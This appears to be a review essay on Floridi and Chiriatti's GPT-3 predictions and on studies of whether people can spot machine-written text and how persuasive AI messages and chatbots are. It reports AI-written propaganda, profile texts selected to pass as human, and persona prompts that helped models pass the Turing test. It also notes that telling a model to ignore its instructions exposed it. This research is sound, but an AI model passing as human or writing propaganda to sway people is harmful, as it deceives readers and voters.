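The semantic test depended on finding questions that a machine could not answer. Such questions stop working as models improve, so a wrong answer can reveal a gap in one version of one model but cannot establish a permanent limit. In 2023 Floridi tried a new question, asking ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and ChatGPT failed to answer "Laura". He reported this failure in the past tense because he expected such errors to disappear as the models kept learning.

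The ethics test is harder to score. Companies now train their models to answer a question instead of continuing it as a story, so the 2020 prompt no longer tests the same thing. Bias remains a concern. Floridi (2024), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the phrase "bias in, bias out" to mean that systems trained on biased data reflect that bias and often amplify it. To measure bias, researchers need to use many prompts and compare the answers, for instance to prompts that differ only in the race of the person described.

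On one reading, this record refutes Floridi and Chiriatti's remark about science fiction. They denied that GPT-3 was even the beginning of general AI, but it led to larger language models that, with post-training and tools, write software and prove famous theorems. Chalmers's suggestion that mindless training might lead to general abilities now looks much better than their dismissal of it. GPT-3 was a step on the way, though people can still disagree about how much of the progress came from predicting text and how much from what companies added later.

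The decoupling thesis can still be true despite all this, because it never required machines to fail. The Riemann proof even illustrates it well. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet know why. However, their failure to understand the proof is not evidence that Claude did not understand it.

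These readings are compatible, because a program could turn out to be an early step towards general AI and still lack understanding. Floridi can therefore keep the decoupling claim and give up the remark about science fiction.

### What could count against decoupling

If no success by a machine can refute the decoupling thesis, what could? Much depends on the definition of intelligence, as Striano notes in *Can artificial agents act?*. If intelligence is simply the ability to solve problems, a machine that solves them is intelligent and the thesis is false by definition. If intelligence requires conscious experience, no theorem or sonnet could count against the thesis, since Floridi and Chiriatti hold that a finished product does not show what produced it.

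Evidence could strengthen or weaken an intermediate version of the argument. A person who can summarise a book can usually also answer questions about it, even when the questions are reworded. If machines succeed without understanding, they should sometimes have one of these abilities without the others. Floridi said in 2023 that they did, describing language models as fragile and their failures as sudden and complete. This version would lose support if models' mistakes came to resemble people's, with related skills improving and declining together, and would gain support if a model that proves theorems kept failing at things any mathematician finds trivial.

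Researchers could also examine a model's internal workings. Blunt suggests that GPT-3 had formed a small mathematical model within the language model. If someone identified such a structure and showed that GPT-3 used it to work out sums, "associating words" would be a poor description of what it did. Floridi could reply that a mechanism for adding is still not a grasp of what numbers are, and he could say this however well machines performed. But if understanding makes no difference to what a machine can do, then its absence is no reason to expect machines to fall short, and decoupling gives no support to the claim that general AI is science fiction.

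### Agency without intelligence

Floridi's later work focuses more on what AI does than on what it lacks. In 2023 he described ChatGPT as a new kind of agent and contrasted it with a sea wave, which also changes the world but cannot learn to change it better. "We have liberated agency from intelligence", he wrote. He also found the popular comparison with parrots only partly helpful, because language models restructure what they have learned into new texts. In a recent law school lecture, announced in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he proposed to stop debating whether AI really thinks and to ask what kind of agents these systems are.

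Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, objects that ChatGPT does not improve by itself, since companies with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and direct it. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Maud van Lier similarly objects that a language model produces a meaningful text only together with a user who chooses the prompt, judges the result and corrects it. On this view, the model and the user form a collaborative agent, which has some intelligence because one part of it is a thinking person.

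The Riemann proof partly fits this description. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work clearly involved a mathematician's judgement, but also an idea he did not supply. Van Lier's objection also applies only "at present", and it weakens as models do more between human instructions.

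Van Lier also doubts that "agent" is the right word. In a 2004 paper, Floridi and Jeff Sanders counted anything that initiates a change in its surroundings as an agent, and accepted that in this respect a man called Jan does not differ from an earthquake. Van Lier finds this too broad to be useful. For her, an agent is something that things can be "up to". It follows stable patterns but can depart from them, a combination she takes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl and calls indeterminate determinability. She leaves open whether a language model qualifies. Its probabilities form a pattern and the random draw allows departures, but she asks whether it can start without a prompt or choose not to answer.

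Wong (2025) objects that Floridi and many others simply assume that artificial systems can act. One reply is to treat agency as a matter of degree. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) describes it by how far a system pursues goals, works autonomously, affects its surroundings directly, plans ahead and acts for reasons. This seems more useful for judging persuasive machines than a yes-or-no answer, because a bot that posts one slogan and a chatbot that pursues a goal over weeks differ in most of these respects.

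### Hypersuasion and the supply of arguments

The dispute about agency affects who counts as the persuader. Philosophers usually define persuasion as intentional, so a machine without intentions could not persuade anyone. Burtell and Woodside drop this requirement and count as persuasion any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's model LaMDA was sentient, though Google had not intended this. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids*, keeps the requirement but applies it to the people who deploy the technology. This makes it clearer who is responsible for a propaganda campaign, but it leaves out cases like Lemoine's, where nobody intended the influence.

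In 2024 Floridi warned of "hypersuasion", his word for AI's pervasive ability to shape people's choices by subtly guiding their thoughts, feelings and actions. It covers recommendation systems, which select what people see, as well as programs that write. He expects hypersuasion to strengthen filter bubbles and sway elections through targeted campaigns. This prediction extends the one he and Chiriatti made in 2020 about tailored text and polarisation, and is much more confident. He accepts that some of this influence may benefit the people it affects, and he recommends privacy protection, competition, accountability and education.

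Burtell and Woodside describe how such influence might work. Political campaigns now rely on advertisements and door-to-door volunteers. A chatbot that already knows a user could instead ask what they thought of last night's debate, then steer the conversation towards one candidate's weaknesses. It could do this with millions of people at once, so an idea would not have to spread from person to person. Automated accounts could also make an opinion look more popular than it is. Power would shift to whoever has the money, personal data and technical skill. They warn that people could eventually lose control over their own future. Most of this is a forecast, but they cite Xiaoice, a companion chatbot whose conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people.

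McKenna takes a middle position. On the evidence then available, AI was about as persuasive as people, and people rarely change each other's political views by much. McKenna therefore considers Floridi alarmist, and doubts that better technology will make AI much more persuasive, because people have evolved to look for signs that someone is untrustworthy. The 2022 critics used the same psychology to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Both may be right, since a reader can miss a factual error, such as a wrong birthplace, and still resist a political argument, such as one for higher taxes.

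McKenna's own worry is about how many arguments language models can produce and who owns the models, and it applies even if every argument is honest. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and no one person can think of them all. People rely on universities, newspapers, think tanks and each other to supply them, in what McKenna calls a marketplace of arguments. A language model can produce arguments for any conclusion in minutes, and only a few companies can afford to build the leading models. Those companies could flood the market with arguments for one side, and a reader who responded sensibly to each argument would still end up with a one-sided view.

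If models persuade no better than people do, the concern that a few companies could dominate persuasion is more convincing than the concern about hypersuasion, but it doesn't follow just from the fact that few companies can build models. Many people who could never afford to train a model can pay to use one, and they can ask it for arguments on any side. To dominate, a few companies would have to tilt what their models write or control which arguments reach readers. A company could tilt what its models write without users noticing, since someone who asks for the best arguments about a tax can't easily see which ones the model left out.

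McKenna also raises a difficulty for rules against such tilting. Suppose a health authority uses a chatbot to persuade hesitant parents to vaccinate their children. If a rule allowed persuasion only for true conclusions, people would disagree about whether it permitted the chatbot, depending on whether they trusted the vaccine. The parents the authority most wants to reach would be the most likely to see the chatbot as propaganda.

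## Experiments on telling machine text from human text

A few months before Floridi and Chiriatti predicted that readers would often not know who had written a text, OpenAI tested whether readers could tell that GPT-3's articles were machine-written.

### Readers and GPT-3

Brown and colleagues took 25 short news articles from newser.com and had GPT-3 and several smaller models write their own versions from the titles and subtitles. About 80 people in the United States judged each model's articles alongside the real ones. Guessing would be right half the time. People were right 86% of the time about a deliberately bad model, 76% about the smallest ordinary one and 52% about GPT-3. The GPT-3 result was no different for longer articles of about 500 words.

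Only 12% of judgements were right for the GPT-3 article that fooled the most people. The article reported that the United Methodist Church had agreed to split over gay marriage, and wrongly added that about 10% of Methodists had left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church, which actually merged with the Methodists that year. Brown and colleagues list factual errors among the signs of machine text, but a reader would need to know some Methodist history to notice this one.

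In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), 780 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each judged whether five passages were written by a human or a machine. The passages were stories, local news or recipes. People were right 57.9% of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2, but 49.9% of the time when it came from GPT-3, about the same as guessing (50%). They were about as confident with GPT-3 as with GPT-2. In the GPT-3 test, they called about two thirds of the passages human, although only half were.

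Clark and colleagues then gave another 1,170 people brief training. Some read advice on what to look for, some practised on three passages and saw the answers explained, and some compared machine and human passages with the same opening. Practising on examples worked best, but accuracy reached only 55%.

People paid $1.25 to judge five passages by strangers have little evidence to judge by and little reason to try hard. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested people who knew the writer's work. They trained GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put the same ten questions to Dennett and to the model. Participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from a set of five that included four from the model, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett picked correctly 51% of the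 time and 302 readers of philosophy blogs 48%, while 98 ordinary participants did little better than guessing.

The experts' 51% is much better than the 52% in OpenAI's test, because they had to choose among five answers instead of two verdicts. But the researchers had expected 80%. Some of the mistakes were reasonable. The model's training text included 15 of Dennett's books and 269 articles, and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, argues that one of its answers may have expressed Dennett's views more faithfully than Dennett's own reply.

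### Misleading cues

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, found evidence that readers fail to recognise machine text because they misread the clues in it, rather than because it contains none. In six experiments, they showed 4,600 people self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and holiday rental sites, and asked which ones a machine had written. In the three main experiments, people were right 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers did not help much, and neither did telling them after each judgement whether they had been right.

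However, the participants agreed with each other more often than they would have by guessing, so they must have shared some rules of thumb. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made people suspect a machine with the features that machine text really had:

| Feature of the self-description | What participants took it to suggest | What it actually suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Machine | Machine |
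| Repetition | Machine | Machine |
| Grammatical problems | Machine | Human |
| Long words or rare word pairs | Machine | Human |
| First-person speech or family topics | Human | Neither |

Participants could have been right 58.8% of the time if they had relied only on nonsense and repetition, which is still poor but better than they did using all their intuitions. Clark and colleagues' readers were just as confused. Some cited spelling and grammar errors as proof of a machine, while others cited them as proof of a person.

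Predictable mistakes are easy to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues trained a program on the participants' judgements, then used it to select the machine-written self-descriptions most likely to pass as human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the self-descriptions people had written. Someone setting up fake profiles could do the same without a more intelligent model, because it takes little intelligence to mention one's family.

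### Questioning the machine

Unlike readers of an article, people in a conversation can ask questions of their choice. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of those with a model.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used Turing's original arrangement. Each interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a model at the same time. The 284 participants were psychology undergraduates and people recruited online, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. Jones and Bergen instructed some models to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. They told others only to convince the interrogator that they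 were human, and gave them some background information.

| System | How often the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without the persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

Interrogators mistook GPT-4.5, in its persona, for the human in 73% of games. If they had found the two impossible to tell apart, they would have chosen each about half the time. The model and the person did differ, but people misread the differences, much as they had with the self-descriptions.

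Turing's prediction, which Floridi and Chiriatti had considered wrong, has therefore come true, about a quarter of a century late. He had predicted that interrogators would correctly identify the person no more than 70% of the time, and with GPT-4.5 they did so 64% of the time even when the model was not given the persona.

Most interrogators made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective, probably because the training text contains many descriptions of such things. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, for instance by telling it to ignore them. Verdicts were also more accurate when interrogators based them on a witness's lack of knowledge. This fits the suggestion by Floridi and Chiriatti's 2022 critics that too much knowledge might reveal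 a machine.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games that lasted 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models passed as human in the longer conversations too. It also suggests that the undergraduates did slightly better than the online participants because the students could ask each other about life on campus.

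This raises the possibility that models pass only where their training text covers the judges' language and culture well. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) tested this in Finnish, which is scarcer in training data than English and differs a lot between formal writing and everyday speech. Each of 36 judges sent questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, which had written its own instructions for playing a human. Seventeen judges were right about which was which, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to fail.

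With only 36 games, though, the result doesn't rule out that judges are right more often than wrong, by up to about 36 percentage points. When judges relied on the language of an answer, such as slang or a missing comma, they were wrong more often than right, by 35 percentage points. They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes.

Questions about more specialised experience can still expose a model. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Floridi and Chiriatti may therefore have been right that questions about experience can be revealing, provided that the judge shares the experience and the training text rarely describes it.

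In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants mistook machine-made group discussions for human ones in 39% of cases, a result relevant to the worry that extremists could fill forums with synthetic conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests on tasks ranging from conversation to describing pictures, and report that the gap between people and AI is narrowing.

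### People who know the style

Some people are very good at recognising machine text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge batches of 60 non-fiction articles. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

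Four of the freelancers did not use language models for writing. They caught 57% of the machine articles but also labeled about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, so they did barely better than chance, though they were confident in their answers. The other five often used models for tasks such as editing and copywriting. They caught 93% of the machine articles in the same batch and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones. Over five batches, the majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

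The heavy users knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. Another clue was that human journalists keep writing "says", whereas the models tended to write "notes" or "explains". The inexperienced readers suspected machine text whenever they saw a fancy word or a neutral tone.

This skill can fail when a model changes. One of the five heavy users caught only five of the 30 articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the 30 it wrote with instructions to sound human. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, as had the judges in Finland. Another wrongly labelled seven of the 30 human articles in the last batch as machine-written. The majority verdict hid these errors, but someone reading alone would have no other verdicts to rely on.

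Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between using chatbots and recognising them. However, frequent chatting is different from editing machine prose for a living, and a few casual messages from a model playing a slangy young person contain little of the style that Russell and colleagues' heavy users had learned. Those five users are too few to show how common the skill is, but their results show that the articles contained plenty of clues, so people can learn to do better than the near-random scores of ordinary readers.

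### Detection software and the base rate

Detection software gives each text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold accuses fewer human writers but misses more machine text. Russell and colleagues ran several detectors on the same 300 articles. The table gives the percentage of machine articles that each method caught, and in the last column the percentage of human articles that it wrongly flagged (the false-positive rate):

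| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to sound human | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five heavy users | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 100 | 0 |
| Pangram | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 2 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 100 | 76.7 | 46.7 | 0.7 |
| Binoculars, strict threshold | 96.7 | 13.3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Pangram and GPTZero are commercial products, and Binoculars is open-source. Binoculars avoided false positives at this threshold but failed to detect machine text that had been paraphrased. Pangram nearly matched the heavy users. These results date from early 2025, and both the detectors and the models have changed since.

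The false-positive rates are also rough, because they are based on only 150 human articles. Pangram's 2% means it wrongly flagged three of them. Its true rate on similar articles could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 6%, and the rate could differ for school essays or for people writing in a second language.

Even an accurate false-positive rate does not tell a teacher or an editor how far to trust a flag. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all the texts that machines wrote. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts and catches 90% of machine texts. If *b* is the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

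P(machine | flagged) = 0.90*b* / [0.90*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*)]

For 10,000 texts, this works out as follows:

| Base rate | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flagged texts that are machine-written | Unflagged texts that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 7,200 | 20 | 99.7% | 29% |

The detector wrongly flags only one human text in a hundred, but when machine text is rare, more than half of the texts it flags are human. When most texts are machine-written, a flag is almost certainly right, but nearly three in ten of the texts that pass are also machine-written. The detector is therefore a poor way to catch cheats when cheating is rare, or to certify human writing on a website full of machine text.

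Repeated checks increase an honest writer's chance of being falsely flagged. If the detector's errors are independent, a student who submits 50 essays of their own has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag. The errors may not be independent, since a student whose natural style resembles a model's could be flagged repeatedly.

### Recognising a text and believing it

Participants in these experiments knew they were looking for machine-written text. People scrolling through comments get no such warning and probably notice less, but they can see who posted a comment and what else the account has posted, which most of the experiments hid. The experiments also used texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, whereas many real texts are a mixture, such as a model's draft that a person has corrected.

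Whether readers recognise a text's source is a separate question from whether they believe the text. A reader could take GPT-3's article about the Methodists for a journalist's work and still doubt that the church would split, or could find an argument for a road charge convincing while knowing that a chatbot wrote it.

In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and rated how far they agreed with it. Their guesses were better than chance but less than 75% accurate. Overall they did not prefer the human justifications, and in particularly hard moral cases they preferred the machine's. But they were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed AI had written it, even when a person had.

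## Experiments with single written messages

The simplest way to test whether fluent machine text changes minds is to have people read one piece of it and then ask them what they believe. Researchers have run this test with lies, propaganda and ordinary political arguments.

### Propaganda and false posts

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) began with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. One article's main point was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each topic, the team gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects to show the style, and generated three new articles.

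In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the topics and rated their agreement with a one-sentence summary of each claim. They also rated the claims from the other four topics without reading about them, which gave the control figure.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
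| GPT-3's articles, all of them | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The best article per topic from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 23 for the originals. A little human help closed most of that gap. In one version, a person read all 18 articles and removed the two that did not make the intended claim. In another, the researchers corrected the English of the example articles and stated the claim plainly in the prompt. With either change, the remaining difference could easily have been due to chance.

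The 52.7% figure deserves less weight because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results themselves to pick the best article on each topic. Some of those articles probably scored highest partly by chance, and a propagandist would have to test articles on readers to make the same choice. The originals also set a fairly low standard, since only 38.7% of respondents found them trustworthy.

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, tested whether people could spot false posts. They showed 697 people tweets about subjects such as vaccines, climate change and homeopathy for cancer. Twitter users wrote half of the tweets and GPT-3 wrote the rest. Participants correctly identified 92% of the users' false tweets and 89% of GPT-3's. The gap was much larger for true tweets. Participants recognised 84% of GPT-3's as true, but only 72% of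 the users'.

In this test, GPT-3's writing did more to help people recognise true tweets than to make false ones believable. Its true tweets may have been clearer than those by users, since participants took about 21 seconds to judge one by GPT-3 and 29 seconds to judge one by a user. GPT-3 produced what the researchers wanted in 99 of 101 requests for accurate tweets but only 80 of 102 requests for false ones, and they left the failures out of the survey. However, participants knew they were taking a quiz about false information, and the researchers didn't measure whether the tweets changed participants' views on vaccines or anything else.

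### Policies people already argue about

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) used more familiar subjects than Saudi funding for a border wall, on which few Americans probably had a firm opinion. In three experiments in late 2022, 4,829 people rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message of about 200 words, and rated the policy again. The control group read about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote one set of messages, and ordinary people recruited online wrote another. In the first experiment, the most persuasive of these human writers could win $100. A third set was made up of machine messages that other participants had picked as the best of five.

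The table gives the attitude shifts, in points:

| Policy | Machine message | Human message | Machine message picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on smoking in public places | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Ban on assault weapons | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Four others, including a carbon tax | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

The machine-written messages persuaded readers about as well as the human-written ones. Across the first two experiments, having a person pick the message added 0.94 points to the effect, though the margin of error just included zero. Selection may have mattered more in Goldstein and colleagues' study because some of GPT-3's articles did not make the intended point.

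Distrust of machines can hardly have affected the results, because 94% of those who read a machine message in the weapons experiment thought a human had written it. Across the first two experiments, readers judged the writers of the machine messages to be better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers. In the weapons experiment, they also thought the human writers told more stories.

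These shifts look much smaller than the 19 points for GPT-3's propaganda, partly because the two studies measured different things. Goldstein and colleagues counted the people who agreed. If 19 in every 100 readers moved from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", one step on a five-step scale, and nobody else moved, the share who agreed would rise by 19 percentage points, but the average on a 0–100 scale would rise by less than 5. The real average may have risen further, since other readers could have moved along the scale without changing whether they agreed.

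Familiarity probably explains much of the rest. Someone who has never thought about a claim has few reasons to doubt an article that asserts it, whereas most Americans have already heard the arguments about guns. The machine-written messages in the first two experiments also had more effect on people who already leaned towards the policy, so they strengthened existing support more than they won over opponents.

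More recent messages have sometimes been more persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written policy messages shifted views by 9.74 points on average, whether or not a label disclosed their source. The policies differed from those in the study by Bai and colleagues, so the larger effect does not show that the models had improved.

### Why larger models gained so little

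To isolate the effect of model size, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models. The smallest had 70 million parameters. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose makers had not disclosed their size, so the researchers assumed each had at least 300 billion. They gave the 22 open models, which anyone can download, the same post-training. All 24 models then wrote three messages on each of ten American political issues, and 25,982 people read one message or none before giving their opinion.

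A model of average size shifted opinion by 5.77 points. Persuasiveness rose with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters:

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(new size / old size)

A model ten times as large therefore gains about 2.9 points. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds 63 billion, and the next 2.9 points would require another 630 billion. This formula may still overstate the gains from size, because a curve that levels off fitted the data somewhat better. That curve implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than one point over a model with 300 billion. Qwen1.5-7B, which has just 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus.

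The researchers looked for features of the messages that could explain this flattening. A crude score predicted which models persuaded best, while length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language did not. The score gave a message one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing the side the prompt had asked for. Models that averaged 2 or less had no persuasive effect, and nearly all the gains came between 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, a model's size no longer predicted its persuasiveness.

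On this explanation, small models persuade less because some of their messages are gibberish, wander off the subject or argue for the wrong side. Larger models make fewer of these mistakes, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus made none that the score could detect, so a still larger model could not persuade more by avoiding them. But the evidence is only a correlation. The researchers could not assign the score at random, and they acknowledge that it may stand in for some other quality that improves along with it.

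This matters for Floridi and Chiriatti's suggestion that style and word choice would make machine-written lies more credible. Fluency seems to work as a threshold. Incoherent text persuades nobody, but past basic competence, better models were little more persuasive. The crude score also combines fluency with relevance, so even the early gains may have come as much from staying on topic as from good prose. The propaganda experiment fits this pattern. The original articles contained typos and grammatical errors, and readers rated GPT-3's articles at least as well written, yet the originals were slightly more persuasive.

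The results support Floridi and Chiriatti's argument about cost much better. A propagandist does not need the best model, or permission from the company that owns it. In a pilot study, training a 7-billion-parameter Meta model on 10,000 general examples of instructions and answers made it about as persuasive as Meta's own tuned version. OpenAI's 2020 policy of reviewing each customer's product would not stop someone from running such a model on their own computer.

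The flattening applies only to increases in model size. Nobody had trained these models specifically to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that such training could raise the limit on how persuasive models can be.

### Machines against human writers

Ordinary people recruited online may not write very persuasively, so Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected messages from professional political consultants for *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. The messages argued both for and against statements on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether American elections are rigged. Among 4,955 participants, GPT-4's messages moved opinion about 3 points further than the consultants' when they argued for a statement, and 2.35 points further when they argued against it.

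The advantage came when GPT-4 argued for positions associated with the American right, such as the claim that elections are rigged. On the opposite positions, GPT-4 and the consultants did about equally well. Three issues are too few to tell whether GPT-4 was especially good at the right-wing arguments or these consultants were especially bad at them. Telling GPT-4 to write as a Democrat or a Republican brought no significant advantage overall. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that tailoring messages to individual readers did not help either.

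A meta-analysis combines results like these into one estimate. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, found seven studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders and met their criteria. These had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 results. For each result they calculated *g*, the difference between model and human in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. They then took a weighted average:

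pooled *g* = Σ *wᵢgᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 1 / (*sᵢ*² + τ²)

Here *sᵢ* is the standard error of result *i*, which is smaller in larger studies, and τ² measures how much the true effects differ between studies. More precise results get more weight, but when τ² is large no single study can dominate.

The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 0–100 scale, that is half a point, with an interval from about 1 point in favour of humans to 2 in favour of models. In the experiments that had a control group, the human texts were persuasive, so matching them does not mean that the machine texts failed to persuade.

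The results behind the average also vary, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of this variation reflects differences between the studies rather than chance. The type of model, the subject and the format (a single message or a conversation) each explained little alone, but together they explained 82% of the variation in true effects. Results were more favourable to the models in conversations than in single messages.

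That 82% is weak evidence. The calculation fitted six numbers to only 12 results, so it could easily fit well by chance, as Hölbling and colleagues warn. It also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4 when the other factors were equal, which is hard to believe. Five of the 12 results came from conversations, so the meta-analysis is even weaker evidence about single messages than its small size suggests.

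A synthesis from July 2026 is more favourable to the models, but for doubtful reasons. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that searches for studies, extracts the numbers and pools them. They tested it on almost the same question as the earlier meta-analysis, which two of them had worked on. The system included eight studies with 20 results and produced a *g* of 0.143 (interval 0.059 to 0.226).

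Taherinezhad and colleagues regard this as close to the earlier figure because it falls within a tolerance of 0.20. But with a tolerance that wide, no difference and a difference of 0.143 would count as the same finding. The question they gave the system also allowed comparisons with messages that no human persuader had written, which may have made the models look better. One of the eight studies should not have been included, because it measured which messages people preferred.

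In *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, Huang and Wang used far more data, from 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, and found AI about as persuasive as people overall. However, the experiments covered many kinds of AI communicators, including virtual assistants and robot journalists, so the result is not conclusive evidence of how well language models write.

### Paid readers and unread posts

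Most of these experiments paid people to read a message they would probably have scrolled past at home. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's effect on a population depends on both how many people see it and how much it moves each of them. Suppose a post appears in a million people's feeds, 2% of them read it, and it shifts those readers by 4 points. The average shift across the million is 0.08 points. A model that wrote twice as persuasively would raise the average to 0.16, as would getting 4% of people to read the original post.

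The experiments also measured opinion within minutes of reading. At the end of the survey, Goldstein and colleagues told respondents that the articles came from propaganda sources and might be false. This protected the respondents, but a later survey of them could not have shown how long they would have believed the claims without the warning.

The choice of issues probably inflated some effects too. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the ten issues in their study of model size partly because earlier research had shown that people could change their minds about them. An operation meant to swing an election would have to change opinions that people hold more firmly.

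Few of these experiments measured what people did afterwards. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots and found that the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign a petition. If the same holds for written messages, ranking models by how much they shift attitudes could mislead anyone worried about behaviour.

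Each reader in these experiments typically saw a single message on a topic, whereas a propagandist with a language model could tell the same story in hundreds of articles that appear to come from independent sources. Repetition might make the story more believable, or readers might tire of it. An experiment with one message cannot show which would happen.

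## Experiments with conversations

In later experiments, people could argue back. Researchers gave a language model a position to defend, paid people to talk with it, and compared their opinions before and after.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran the largest of these trials, with 19 models, 707 political statements and a total of 76,977 UK adults across three experiments. Participants rated a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them of it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

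Hackenburg and colleagues first tested whether conversation was more persuasive than a fixed text by having some participants only read a 200-word message by the same model. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. The researchers give these advantages as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

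Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from interactive messages over a generic one. However, a gain of about 3 points is easy to miss without a very large sample, so the bigger trial is stronger evidence.

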